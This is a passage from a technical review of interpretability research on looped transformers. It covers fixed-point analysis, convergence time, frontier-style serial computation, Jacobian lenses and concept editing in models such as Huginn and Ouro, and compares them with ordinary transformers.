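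One reason for the usual preference may be that gradient descent favours small weights. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, analysed a linear network that must reproduce a number after a delay. The solution with the smallest weights holds the number in a single direction that barely decays, and gradient descent from small starting weights finds a similar one. The solution that minimizes activity instead passes the number along a chain of many directions and amplifies it just in time for the output. This analysis covers one simple task, but it agrees with Kim's finding that the starting weights matter.

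Larger models, such as language models, might vary less from one random seed to the next than Kim's networks do. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,400 networks and showed that harder tasks and larger networks both made the dynamics more alike. Kim's task is very simple and the networks are tiny, so both factors favour variety. Testing whether larger models vary less would require training the same large looped model several times.

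### One token and a penalty on movement

Kim's networks process only one token, so attention always gives that token a weight of 1 and reduces to multiplying its vector by fixed matrices. The experiment therefore tests a looped network with a transformer's layers, but not the exchange of information between tokens, which is the main feature that distinguishes a transformer from other networks.

The theory may still carry over to longer inputs. With causal attention, each token has its own loop map once the earlier tokens have settled, so each token can have its own fold. Kim's equation could describe that fold even with 5,280 coordinates per token, if only one eigenvalue is close to 1. It is still unknown whether language models make decisions this way.

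The training objective also limits what we can conclude from the counts, because it penalizes states for moving, which probably makes stable points more common. Huginn's training has no such penalty. The network that circulated despite the penalty shows that penalizing movement doesn't guarantee a fixed point, but we can't infer from the five folds how often folds occur without the penalty.

Finally, Kim's evidence is a single number that can be increased gradually, whereas a prompt consists of separate words. A researcher could still blend the encoded inputs of two prompts and follow the fixed points from one to the other, although the blends in between would not correspond to any text. A simpler test would be to run a model like Huginn on many prompts and count the tokens whose answers are still undecided after 32, 64 and 128 loops. If folds cause the slowest decisions, the count should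 eventually fall by about three quarters each time the number of loops doubles.

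## The computation before convergence, which fixed-point tools miss

Two looped models can settle in the same state after very different computations. The prefix-sum model described earlier can take 20 loops on a string of 20 bits, because it works from left to right. Another model could use attention to count the ones up to each position and write all the answers in its first loop. If both models run for 40 loops, their last 20 loops look the same.

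*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that several common measurements miss the computation before convergence, and proposes one that captures it.

### What the last loops can't reveal

Suppose the state reaches a fixed point h* at loop s, and the model runs on to loop T. The proposition has three parts:

1. Skipping k loops after loop s doesn't change the output, as long as k is at most T − s.
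2. The Jacobian of the loop map is the same at every loop from s on.
3. The same holds for anything else that a researcher computes from the state at a single loop, such as attention patterns or a graph of how features influence one another.

Since F(h*, e) = h*, applying F to h* any number of times returns h*, so the model outputs h* with or without the skipped loops. The Jacobian and the other quantities depend only on the state, the input and the weights, none of which change after loop s. The proof does not depend on the states before loop s, so the results hold equally for a model that worked step by step and for one that jumped to the answer.

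Skip tests are even weaker in looped models. In an ordinary transformer, skipping layer 5 is a different experiment from skipping layer 20. But when the map and input stay the same across loops, skipping any k of T loops gives the same state as running T − k loops, wherever the skip begins. Zhang and colleagues also describe a finer test that varies where the skip begins, but this can't change the result in such a model.

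Most trained models only come close to a fixed point. If each of the last k steps has length at most ε, skipping k loops moves the final state by at most k·ε, so the skip test still shows almost no effect.

Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped transformers. Half computed prefix sums, and the other half added 1 to a binary number, which requires carrying. The models also differed in input injection, position codes, the number of loops and the random seed. All 64 had perfect accuracy on the lengths they had trained on. On longer inputs their accuracy ranged from 0 to 1, and even models that differed only in the seed ranged from 0.10 to 0.95.

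The usual measurements didn't distinguish good models from bad ones. In the 50 models with enough solved examples to test, skipping one loop never changed a correct answer. The similarity of Jacobians between loops ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 in every model. No measure of similarity between loops had a rank correlation with accuracy on longer inputs above 0.32 in absolute value.

The proposition explains the skip result well, since the states moved by less than 1% of their length per loop over the last third of the run. It explains the similarity scores less well. Successive Jacobians should agree perfectly at a fixed point, so scores as low as 0.85 must include loops in which the state was still changing. The proposition also doesn't imply that these scores would fail to rank the models, which is an empirical finding about this group of models.

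### Convergence time

The alternative is convergence time, which records when the decoded answer stops changing. Zhang and colleagues measure it separately for each position, take the slowest position, and plot the result against the length of the input. The way it grows indicates the method:

| Growth | Loops for 8, 64 and 512 positions, for example | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2, 2, 2 | a shortcut that handles all positions at once, or refinement of a first guess |
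| Logarithmic | 3, 6, 9 | a parallel scan |
| Linear | 8, 64, 512 | serial computation |

A parallel scan combines neighbouring positions into pairs, then pairs into fours, then fours into eights, so each loop doubles the length of input combined at each position.

As a check, they trained a model on prefix sums while revealing only one more token per loop, which forced it to work serially. Its convergence time grew by exactly one loop per token. The measure needs correct answers at several lengths, and it can never exceed the number of loops the model runs. It also records when the answer becomes readable, which may be later than when the model computes it.

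### A frontier that moves at the trained speed

Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments on sequences of rearrangements, similar to the five-object task that Movahedi and colleagues gave their fixed-point reasoner. Each token is a rearrangement of a few objects, and at every position the model must output the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. The S4 version uses all 24 rearrangements of four objects, S5 uses all 120 rearrangements of five objects, and A5 uses the 60 of those that consist of an even number of swaps.

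For S4, a shortcut with a fixed number of steps exists in theory, and for all three, a parallel scan would need a number of loops that grows only logarithmically with sequence length. The trained models used neither method. In every model that learned S4 or A5, the correct answers formed an unbroken block at the start of the sequence. The end of this block, called the frontier, moved forward by a fixed number of positions per loop.

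In an S5 model with a speed of one position per loop, accuracy over 32 positions was 13% after 4 loops, 26% after 8, 51% after 16 and 99% after 32. These values are close to the roughly 13%, 25%, 50% and 100% expected if the frontier advances one position per loop and the model guesses at the positions beyond it.

The training schedule sets the speed. If a model always trains with half as many loops as positions, it has to solve two positions per loop to finish, and it learns to do just that. These are the results for the smallest S4 models:

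| Loops in training for n positions | Speed needed to finish | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Across 23 models, the measured speed scaled as the required speed to the power 0.98 ± 0.04, where an exponent of 1 would mean exact proportionality. A model must reach at least the required speed to succeed, but it is surprising that training didn't produce faster ones, although Zhang and colleagues haven't shown that faster solutions would be equally easy to learn. The rule has exceptions. Prefix-sum models never went slower than about one position per loop, however many loops they had, and A5 models reached only about 2.5 positions per loop when the schedule required 4.

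Further training changes the speed of an existing model. A5 models sped up from 1.0 to 2.0 when they continued training on a schedule with few loops. An S4 model slowed from 2.4 to 1.2 on a schedule with as many loops as positions.

Extra loops at test time help if the frontier hasn't reached the end. Small S4 models trained with about 8 loops for 32 positions answered 69% correctly after 8 loops and 97% after 16. Accuracy fell to 78% by 48 loops, so these models don't hold their answers at a stable fixed point, and the proposition doesn't cover the late part of their runs.

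Zhang and colleagues tested whether the computation happens at the frontier by patching states. They replaced the state at one position and loop with a state from elsewhere, then let the model finish. Only the answers at the patched position and later ones changed. Attention that looks only backwards would guarantee this, so it is more informative to look at which later positions changed. Later positions kept their answers if the frontier had already passed them and became wrong if it had not. The boundary between the two groups moved at the speed measured earlier.

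An A5 model restored the correct value at the patched position itself within one loop, but two S4 models and an S5 model kept the wrong value there until the end.

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) independently found a frontier in one of two looped designs. Their models start from an entity and follow a list of relations, each leading to another entity. In that design, which has no input injection, the k-th entity on the path becomes readable at the position of the k-th relation, and this frontier advances one or two positions per loop. When they replaced the state at position 5 with one from a run that started at a different entity, the model's final answer matched the altered path in 73% of cases, although these paths had 14 relations and the training paths had at most 11.

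The second design has input injection and stores the current entity only at the answer position. Each loop fetches the next relation and overwrites the entity. Both designs work serially, so convergence time would grow with path length in both, and telling them apart requires decoding and patching.

Patching can also trace step-by-step search in models that don't loop over depth. In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) studied a model that feeds its output vector back in as an extra position. When they changed a link deep in a graph, transplanting an early vector from the changed run had little effect, but transplanting a later one often changed the answer.

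### Tied and untied weights

Ordinary transformers seem to solve these rearrangement tasks differently. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues, in which such models learned parallel methods, and conclude that weight tying leads models to learn a serial method instead. The tied models still learned a serial method when given learned position codes, which a parallel scan would need to find the right elements to combine.

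Their own comparison of tied and untied networks is less conclusive because it measured accuracy, not the method the networks used. They trained networks with an effective depth of 12 layers, using between 1 and 12 different sets of weights. The table shows the accuracy with 1 set and with 12 on sequences of 64 rearrangements, twice the longest training length.

| Task and comparison | One set of weights | Twelve sets |
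|---|---|---|
| S4, same number of parameters | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| S4, same width | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| A5, same number of parameters | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A5, same width | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The tied network does better than the untied one when both have the same number of parameters. At equal width, the untied network does slightly better, but it has about ten times as many parameters. Measuring how the solved region grows from layer to layer in the untied networks would test more directly whether they use a parallel method.

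### One set of weights, different steps

Sharing weights doesn't guarantee that every loop does the same job, although a frontier with a constant speed suggests that they do. The earlier map h' = 2·h + 3 moves a state of −2 by 1 and a state of 1 by 4, because the size of the step depends on the state.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, show something similar in looped transformers that take walks on a graph. Each node has one successor, and the model must name the node eight steps from the start. The model was trained only on the final answer. When they decoded its state after every loop, the prediction advanced by one node per loop on some graphs and by two on others, and it stayed at the target after reaching it.

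They then tried to control the next step without changing the block. After six loops they inserted a small linear layer that changes each token's vector separately and so can't look anything up in the graph. They trained one such layer to make the next loop advance by one node and another to make it advance by two. On new graphs, these worked 99.6% and 98.2% of the time. Accuracy fell with repeated use, and by the third use in a row the one-node layer was right only 56% of the time.

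Much of this choice depends on attention. Wu and colleagues copied the second layer's attention weights from a two-node run into a one-node run, without changing the information that attention retrieves. This raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. Another experiment used a version of Ouro fine-tuned to track an object through a series of handovers. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads in the last loop reproduced nearly all of a similar layer's effect, giving 248 correct answers out of 256 compared with 251.

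Whether the model keeps its answer when run for extra loops also depends on training. It kept the same node in a ninth loop when the training loss scored only the node after loop 8, but moved on to the next node when the loss scored the node at every loop.

The Jacobian at the resting state therefore describes the block while it holds an answer. We may learn little from it about how the same block takes a step of one or two nodes.

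### How much of the benefit is repetition

Researchers often measure what the later loops contribute by leaving them out and checking how much worse the predictions get. Dau and colleagues argue that this mixes several effects, because a shortened run applies the block fewer times, omits some distinct iterations, and gives the output layer states of a kind it was not trained on.

Their depth-control protocol separates these effects in Sona, which applies one block four times and then a second block four times. The key step is to repeat a single iteration until the model has made all eight applications. The loss below is in nats, and a loss 1 nat lower means the model gives the correct token about 2.7 times as much probability.

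| What Sona runs | Loss |
|---|---|
| The first iteration, once | 2.643 |
| The first iteration, eight times | 1.960 |
| The first four iterations, with the fourth repeated to make eight | 1.999 |
| All eight iterations, using both blocks | 1.217 |

The full run is 1.425 nats better than a single iteration. Repeating the first iteration recovers 48% of that difference. Using four distinct iterations instead adds nothing, and about 55% of the difference appears only when the second block runs. In a second checkpoint, repetition accounts for 42% and distinct iterations for 0.5%.

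Dau and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the apparent benefit of depth "is not depth", which is a strange way to describe a looped model, because its depth consists of repetition. Sona's first four iterations share the same weights and differ mainly in the learned signal that marks each one, so the comparison shows that those signals hardly matter. It doesn't show that repetition is useless. In the prefix-sum loop, applying one map eight times solves eight positions, and the protocol would attribute all of that to the number of applications. Repetition might also contribute to the computation in Sona, or it might only bring the state into a range suited to the output layer.

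The output layer accounts for some of the gap, since rescaling the output probabilities separately for each depth removed a quarter of it. In another Sona checkpoint, rescaling removed 30%. That share fell to 5% after 1,000 more training steps with random depth, but only to 27% after 1,000 more steps at fixed depth. Shortening a model's runs is therefore a better way to measure its depth if it was trained with random depth, as Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn.

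The repetition test is uninformative for Huginn, because its loop has a single block and no iteration signals, so every run already repeats the same block. In the simpler test, going from 1 to 32 loops lowers Huginn's loss by 1.83 nats, but only about 0.001 nats of that comes after loop 16. Skipping the last 16 loops would therefore barely change the loss, as expected near a fixed point. This doesn't explain how the first 16 loops produce the improvement.

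### Looking for intermediate steps in Huginn

Zhang and colleagues didn't measure convergence times in Huginn or Ouro, because tokens and answer formats in language models make the measure harder to apply. The closest evidence comes from attempts to read Huginn's state during the loop.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn problems such as (9 + 8) * 2 and told it to answer without writing out any steps. If the model works through them step by step in its state, the sum in brackets, 17, should become readable first and the final answer, 34, a few loops later.

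They used two decoders. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix directly to a state from the middle of the computation and ranks all possible tokens. The coda lens first runs the state through the two coda layers, as Huginn does at the end of a normal run.

The two decoders produced different kinds of tokens from the same states. After the last layer of the core, the coda lens produced digits, while the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse". After the first layer, the logit lens produced mostly digits, while the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification". These results fit the finding of Blayney and colleagues that each layer in Huginn's loop has its own fixed point, and they mean that a single decoder can't follow the computation through all four layers.

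Huginn answered only 19% of the 2,000 problems correctly, so Lu and colleagues focused on 67 correctly answered problems whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. Using the best layer for each decoder, they found no delay between the two results. Both rose quickly through the ranking in the first few loops, and the final answer generally ranked higher. In most examples the order reversed around loop 6. They suggest this could mean that the model was re-evaluating its answer, but they didn't investigate further.

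More loops helped little on GSM8K when Huginn had to answer directly. Its accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32 and then levelled off. When it wrote out its steps and used 64 loops, it scored 24.9% under the same strict marking.

Lu and colleagues say that this doesn't rule out hidden steps. Because accuracy was so low and the answers were single digits, some of the 67 correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Lu and colleagues also decoded only the last token of the prompt. In the frontier design of Liang and colleagues, the intermediate results appear at earlier positions, where this search would have missed them. Huginn could likewise store the sum at the closing bracket.

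*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) repeated the search in a 30-million-parameter model trained only on chains of made-up facts. None of the intermediate results became readable through the output matrix. The final answer appeared suddenly, with its lead over the best wrong answer typically growing by 6 to 10 logits in a single loop. A lead of 6 logits makes the right answer about 400 times as likely as its closest rival. The median loop at which the answer appeared rose from 1 for a single fact to 4 for chains of ten, so the model was doing more work on harder problems even though the steps weren't readable.

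After that loop the answer stayed the same, but the state kept moving. About 96% of this movement (measured by squared length) changed only the state's length, and the normalization before the output removes such changes. A test based on distance would classify the state as unsettled even though its direction and the answer had settled.

Lam-Muir mentions another looped model, DiscoLoop, whose intermediate results are readable, and suggests that readability depends on how a model is trained. It also depends on the task. Some of Liang and colleagues' models solved long arithmetic problems modulo 50 although most of the early intermediate results were barely readable. The models may never have computed those results exactly. For example, 3 and 8 give the same result when multiplied by 10 modulo 50, so a model that will multiply by 10 next doesn't have to distinguish them.

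A result that a decoder can read from the state isn't always one the model can use, either. In the frontier design, an entity the model had just computed worked well as the starting point for the next relation. After a few more loops, the decoder still identified the entity 97% of the time, but the probability of the correct next entity had dropped from 0.65 to 0.04. Decoding alone would have missed this drop. Adding one fixed vector to the state restored the probability to 0.70.

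### What fixed-point analysis can still show

The proposition covers only measurements taken after the state has settled. Sussillo and Barak's search also finds saddles and slow points that the state passes before settling. A saddle like those in their three-bit memory can determine the outcome well before the state settles.

In Kim's networks, for example, the derivatives at a fold predicted, to within a few percent, how many loops a hard decision would take. Kim also derives that, near a fold, problems still undecided after N loops will need about 2N loops in total on average.

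Even the Jacobian at the resting state can reveal how the state got there, provided that the block still works in the same way once it has finished. Suppose each position keeps a running total by adding its own number to its left neighbour's total. For three positions, the Jacobian at every state is

J = [ 0 0 0 ; 1 0 0 ; 0 1 0 ]

As in the earlier ten-token example, all the eigenvalues are zero, so they don't show that the process is serial. But the 1s below the Jacobian's diagonal show that each position reads its left neighbour. The Jacobian is the same in every loop, so comparing loops would reveal nothing, but the entries of a single Jacobian show the whole method.

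In the trained frontier models, a Jacobian computed at the end of the run would probably miss how positions influenced each other. The patching experiments showed that a position ignores changes to its left once the frontier has passed, so the entries that link positions should be close to zero by the end, even though the computation depended on those links earlier. A researcher would have to compute the Jacobian at the frontier while it is still moving.

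Other properties can be found by examining the resting states. The A5 model that repairs a patched value returns to the same resting state, while the models that keep the wrong value must have several resting states, or at least several very slow points, for the same input. A search for fixed points should find this difference. Measuring convergence time can't, because both kinds of model solve their positions at a steady speed.

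## What looped models show about ordinary transformers

It is tempting to use looped models to explain ordinary ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. Looped and ordinary transformers compute in similar ways.
2. Looped transformers settle at fixed points.
3. Therefore, fixed points help explain how ordinary transformers compute.

The evidence below suggests that the first premise is partly true. The second holds for Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama, but not for Ouro. Even if both were true of every model, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the similarity might be unrelated to the fixed points.

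The argument also goes from a special case, where the weights are equal, to the general case. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) compares looped models with untied versions, in which each loop has its own copy of the block.

When training could change the copies separately, the untied networks' loss was only about 0.013 nats lower on average (about 1.3% lower perplexity), for two loops and equal width. But similar loss doesn't show that two networks work the same way. All of Kim's small networks had perfect accuracy, yet they used different mechanisms.

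### Stages of inference

Comparing what the layers do gives better evidence for the first premise. In ordinary transformers, layers at different depths tend to do different jobs, which researchers call stages of inference. Early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers form representations useful for many tasks, and late layers refine the next-token prediction. Blayney and colleagues tested whether looped models go through these stages once over the whole run or repeat them in every loop.

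They measure mixing by how evenly each token spreads its attention. If token i gives weight aᵢⱼ to token j, the entropy of its weights is

H(aᵢ) = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · log aᵢⱼ

The mixing score is the average of H(aᵢ) / log i over all tokens except the first, which can attend only to itself. Dividing by log i, the largest possible entropy over i tokens, puts each token's value between 0 and 1. For example, the fourth token scores 1 if it attends equally to all of the first four tokens, 0.5 if it attends equally to only two of them, and 0 if it attends to only one.

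A layer with a low score can still move information. An attention head that copies everything from the previous token scores 0, as does a head that always attends to the first token and takes no information from it.

For the second stage, Blayney and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the states at every virtual layer to answer multiple-choice science questions. For the third, they applied the model's own output layer to the same states. The classifier's accuracy tended to peak in the middle of the block, and the output layer's accuracy rose towards the end, much as in ordinary models.

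For a more precise comparison, the table shows how closely the rise and fall of the mixing score across layers matched that of an ordinary model, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Looped model | Ordinary model | Correlation | Layers that run once | Settles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.89 | 8 of 14 | yes |
| Parcae, 770 million parameters | Parcae trained with one loop | 0.81 | two thirds | yes |
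| Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.47 | none | no |
| Huginn | Llama-3.2-1B | −0.24 | 4 of 8 | yes |

The two highest correlations partly reflect layers outside the loop. Each comparison covers the prelude, one pass through the core, and the coda, so more than half the layers compared in the retrofitted Llama and in Parcae run only once. The retrofitted Llama's layers also come from the model it is compared with. In the retrofitted model, the prelude and coda handle the first and last stages, and the loop repeats the middle ones.

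Ouro is a harder test because all its layers loop and it was trained from scratch. Its correlation with Llama was 0.64 in the first loop and averaged 0.47 over four loops. Since Ouro has no coda, each loop ends with a state close to a prediction, and the first layers of the next loop turn that state back into a more general representation.

Huginn doesn't match the ordinary model at all. Its classifier accuracy rose over about ten loops before levelling off, so it seems to build its representations gradually. Blayney and colleagues attribute the mismatch in mixing to Huginn's normalization of the residual stream. In many ordinary models, a few entries of the stream become extremely large, which makes attention concentrate on one token. Normalization prevents this growth. When they removed the large entries from the retrofitted Llama, its stages no longer resembled those of an ordinary model.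 This supports their explanation, but training Huginn without the extra normalization would test it more directly.

The table also shows that a looped model can resemble an ordinary model without settling, as Ouro does, or settle without resembling one, as Huginn does. Llama goes through the stages without having any loop that could settle, so the stages don't require a fixed point. In a looped model, settling keeps the stages the same when the model runs for extra loops. Ouro doesn't settle, and its stages drift when it runs for many more loops than in training.

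Training history can also shape the stages. Zhu and colleagues made the larger Ouro by duplicating the 24 layers of the smaller one, and each half of its 48-layer block goes through the stages separately. To test whether stages arise without such help, Blayney and colleagues trained small models from scratch with four loops and a loss only on the final output, and the models still developed repeating stages. Adding input injection, which usually helps a loop settle, made the last loop more like an ordinary model and the earlier loops less like one.

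### The Jacobian lens

Stages describe roughly what a layer does, but not which concepts the model is representing. Wang and Reid looked at those concepts using a tool that Gurnee and colleagues had developed for ordinary transformers.

The logit lens works poorly if middle layers represent concepts differently from the last layer, because it applies the output matrix to their states directly. The Jacobian lens first converts the state into the form that a later layer uses. If hᵥ is the state at the layer of interest and hₜ is the state at a later target layer, the lens is the matrix

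Jᵥ = average over many texts of ∂hₜ / ∂hᵥ

Multiplying hᵥ by this matrix estimates its effect on the target state, and the output matrix turns the result into words.

For example, suppose the output matrix maps the first coordinate to "Italy" and the second to "France", and the layers between an intermediate state and the output matrix swap the two coordinates. The logit lens decodes the intermediate state (0, 1) as "France". The Jacobian lens swaps the coordinates first, giving (1, 0), and correctly decodes the state as "Italy".

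Researchers can also use the same matrix to edit a state. For any word, it gives the direction in hᵥ that most increases the word's score at the target. They can remove that direction, or replace it with the direction for another word, and see whether the model's answer changes.

The lens averages effects across texts, so strong effects can cancel. If raising a coordinate raises the target on one text and lowers it by the same amount on another, the average is zero. More of these effects cancel over long distances, which limits the lens's range. The lens also misses any concept that the model is holding in memory but not currently using to predict the next token.

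In an ordinary model, Gurnee and colleagues found a band of middle layers where the lens could read concepts and edits could change the answer. They call this band a global workspace, after a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a limited set of contents available to many processes at once. Wang and Reid tested whether looped models also have one, but made no claims about consciousness.

To apply the lens to a loop, they treated every virtual layer as a separate layer. Ouro-2.6B then has 192 layers. Huginn, run for 16 loops, has 68, which is close to the 64 of Qwen3.6-27B, the ordinary model in the comparison. They fitted every lens on the same 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

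A single lens aimed at the final state failed on both looped models. In Ouro's first three loops it produced only punctuation, so Wang and Reid fitted a separate lens aimed at the end of each loop. These lenses found the right concepts from the second loop on. In Huginn, they first used four lenses, and concepts seemed to build up from loop to loop. When they used a lens for every loop, concepts appeared at a nearly constant level through the middle of the run. The apparent build-up came from uneven distances between the layers and the targets of the four lenses.

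### Ouro rebuilds its concepts

One prompt asked for the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". In Ouro's first loop, the lens showed words such as "boots" and "shoe". In the second, it showed "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, and the concept was still present in loops 3 and 4.

However, a lens from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3 lost "Italy", even though both states contained it. In Qwen, a lens spanning a similar number of layers kept it. Wang and Reid conclude that Ouro converts its concepts into predicted words at the end of each loop and rebuilds them in the next. They attribute this to Ouro's training, which scores the predictions after every loop. The lens alone can't establish that the concepts are converted and rebuilt, because it would also fail if they survived in a form that no average linear map can capture.

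Their editing experiments are stronger evidence. They replaced one concept with another partway through the computation and checked whether the answer changed to match. The edit worked in 38% of trials when applied in loops 2, 3 and 4, but in only 21% when applied in loop 2 alone. When the loop 2 edit failed, the new answer ranked around seventh at the end of loop 2 and 44th by loop 4, while the original returned to first place. Editing only loop 4 worked in 25% of trials. No later loop could undo that edit, but the original answer was already well established by then.

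When Wang and Reid removed a single concept from loop 2 of Ouro, none of 42 correct answers changed. When they instead removed ten directions at every position, only six stayed correct. Ouro has no input injection, so loop 3 doesn't receive the prompt again and has to rebuild the concept from what remains in the state.

### Huginn recomputes its answer from the input

In Huginn, each lens worked only for about two loops before its target. For a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, the lens aimed at loop 4 showed "Tokyo" in loops 2 and 3, and the lens aimed at loop 16 showed it in loops 14 and 15. The answer was therefore present throughout, but no single lens could detect it in every loop. Edits also worked only over a short range. Changing the last section of the run worked exactly as well as changing three sections, and changing only the second-to-last section had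 almost no effect.

The answer could persist because the state stores it or because each loop computes it again from the injected input. Wang and Reid tested this by switching the injected input partway through to one from a prompt that differed by one word. Huginn changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, including those where the switch came at loop 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two loops. Removing the injected input also destroyed the answer within a loop or two, but that is weaker evidence because Huginn never ran without it in training.

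A loop with a stable fixed point should behave this way. In the worked example h' = 0.5·h + e, the state rests at 6 when e = 3. If e then changes to 5, the state moves to 8, 9 and 9.5, approaching the new fixed point at 10, and the old value soon stops mattering. Huginn's behaviour is similar to the path independence that Anil and colleagues measured in small networks, but six prompt changes are too few to show that it holds in general.

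An ordinary transformer can't maintain an answer in this way because the encoded text enters only at the first layer, and later layers receive only the states that earlier layers pass on. So the clearest sign of a fixed point in Wang and Reid's study depends on a part that ordinary transformers don't have.

### Comparing all three models

If looped models worked alike and differently from ordinary ones, Qwen should stand apart from the other two. It doesn't.

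| Test | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes when a concept is replaced | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Model reports a replaced concept among its top five words | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Model names a newly inserted concept as its first choice | never | 31% | never |
| Agreement between one long lens and two shorter ones | 0.69–0.95 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.25–0.84 |

Huginn's 13% is partly due to its weakness on the task, since it answered only 44% of the questions correctly without any edit.

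The last row compares a lens from an early layer to a late one with the product of two lenses that meet in between. The chain rule makes these equal for a single text, but averaging over texts can make them differ. Suppose the two halves of the computation both multiply a change by 1 on some texts and both multiply it by −1 on equally many others. The whole computation then always multiplies the change by 1, but each half averages to zero, so the product of the averages is also zero. A low value means that the two halves vary together from text to text. Qwen's value lies between those of the looped models.

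Both looped models have a workspace in Gurnee and colleagues' sense, which broadly supports the first premise. But Wang and Reid tested only one main model of each type, and these differ in size, training and architecture, so they can't tell which differences come from looping.

### A deeper network and a repeated program

A looped model can be described as a deeper network that reuses its weights, or as one program that runs several times. Wang and Reid find that either description can be right, depending on where the measurement ends.

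Suppose a looped model applies the update h' = 0.5·h + 3 four times. Adding 1 to the state before the last loop raises the final state by 0.5, but adding 1 before the first loop raises it by only 0.0625. The effect on the final state therefore differs from loop to loop, as it does across the layers of a deep network. If we instead measure the effect at the end of the loop where we made the change, it is always 0.5, because every loop applies the same update.

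Although Ouro's loops share weights, lenses targeting the final output were no more similar for the same layer in different loops than for layers in general. Their average cosine similarity was 0.676, slightly below the 0.711 for all pairs of layers. When the lenses instead targeted the end of the layer's own loop, the similarity for the same layer rose to 0.885, compared with 0.716 for different positions in the loop.

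In Huginn, lenses aimed at loops 8 and 12 had a cosine similarity of 0.9991 when they started equally far from their targets. Shifting one by a whole loop reduced the similarity to 0.43. A researcher can therefore fit a lens for one loop and reuse it for others, which saves a lot of computation.

The figure of 0.9991 is less informative about how Huginn finds an answer. Zhang and colleagues' proposition implies that agreement would be perfect in any fully settled model, however it reached its final state. By loop 8, answers such as "Tokyo" had already been readable for several loops. Comparing loops 1, 2 and 3 would better show whether the early computation repeats.

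An ordinary model has depth but no loop whose end could serve as a common reference point, so only the first description can be used for it.

### Looking for a loop in an ordinary model

An ordinary transformer might behave as though it had a loop if its layers had learned nearly the same function. The best evidence for this comes from vision transformers, which process pieces of an image as tokens. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) observed that neighbouring layers in these models form a few groups with similar states, and tested whether one repeated block could replace each group.

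The replacement blocks were trained to reproduce the original model's state after every layer, as well as its final output. For DINOv2, a widely used vision model, two repeated blocks recovered 96% of the original accuracy on a standard image-classification test, and three recovered 98%. Swapping layers within a group preserved accuracy, but swapping them between groups ruined it. Vision transformers were also easier to copy if their training had randomly skipped layers, perhaps because each layer then has to accept input from several earlier layers.

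If a looped model reproduces an ordinary network's states, that doesn't prove the ordinary network contains a loop. Suppose an ordinary network has three layers that add 3, 1.5 and 0.75. Starting from 0, its state goes to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, exactly as it would in the loop h' = 0.5·h + 3. But starting from 100, the ordinary network ends at 105.25, while the loop reaches 17.75 after three steps. The loop has a fixed point at 6 and halves any disturbance at each step, whereas none of the three layers has a fixed point and disturbances pass through them unchanged.

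Disturbing the original model is therefore a better test than copying its path. Jacobs and colleagues report that small disturbances in vision transformers tend to correct themselves, and that the direction of the state converges towards a region that depends on the image's class. This is the strongest evidence for fixed-point-like behaviour in an ordinary model, but it covers a limited number of layers, and any exact fixed point found in the recurrent copy is a property of that copy. *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (2026) proposes another explanation for the groups of similar layers, that each group approximates a single step. If one step can replace a whole group, the group's work may not need repetition.

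Dau and colleagues ran only the first 14 of the 28 layers of the language model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which gave a perplexity of about 13,000. When they repeated the fourteenth layer to restore the full depth, perplexity worsened to 3.7 million. In their looped model Sona, however, repeating the first iteration greatly improved the predictions.

This doesn't rule out a hidden loop made of several layers, because the test repeated only one layer. McLeish and colleagues turned groups of Llama's layers into a working loop, but they had to continue training the model. Their result shows how easily an ordinary model can become looped, but gives little evidence of whether it was already behaving like a loop.

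### Weight tying changes how a model solves a problem

Looped and ordinary models can also solve the same problem in different ways. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds to follow links around a ring of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the links in shuffled order, and the model has to name the node a given number of steps from the start. Each intermediate node is known, so a linear classifier can show when it becomes readable in the state.

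One experiment compared a looped model with four layers and eight loops to an ordinary model with 32 layers. Both apply 32 layers in sequence, but the ordinary model has eight times as many parameters. At a learning rate of 0.001, all five looped models solved the task and none of the ordinary ones did. At 0.0003, all five looped models and four of the five ordinary ones solved it.

In a looped model that solved four-step problems, the nodes became readable one after another, a few layers apart, and the model reached the answer by layer 16. In an ordinary model that also solved them, none of the nodes after the start was readable in the first 25 layers, and all four became readable between layers 26 and 30. Replacing the looped model's intermediate state with one from a run with a different starting node showed that the model used these nodes to find its answer.

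Zhang and colleagues recorded only accuracy when they compared tied and untied models. This experiment looks inside the networks, though on a different task. The ordinary model could in principle have learned the looped solution by giving each group of four layers the same weights, but training led it to a different solution. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer an ordinary model's method from a looped one.

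The experiment has some limits. The ordinary model may have computed the nodes earlier in a form that a linear classifier can't read. The looped models also received a signal marking each loop and used a different initialization. And weight tying is not the only way to get a step-by-step solution. When Sesodia and colleagues trained an ordinary model to make predictions at three intermediate layers, the nodes also became readable gradually, although at uneven intervals.

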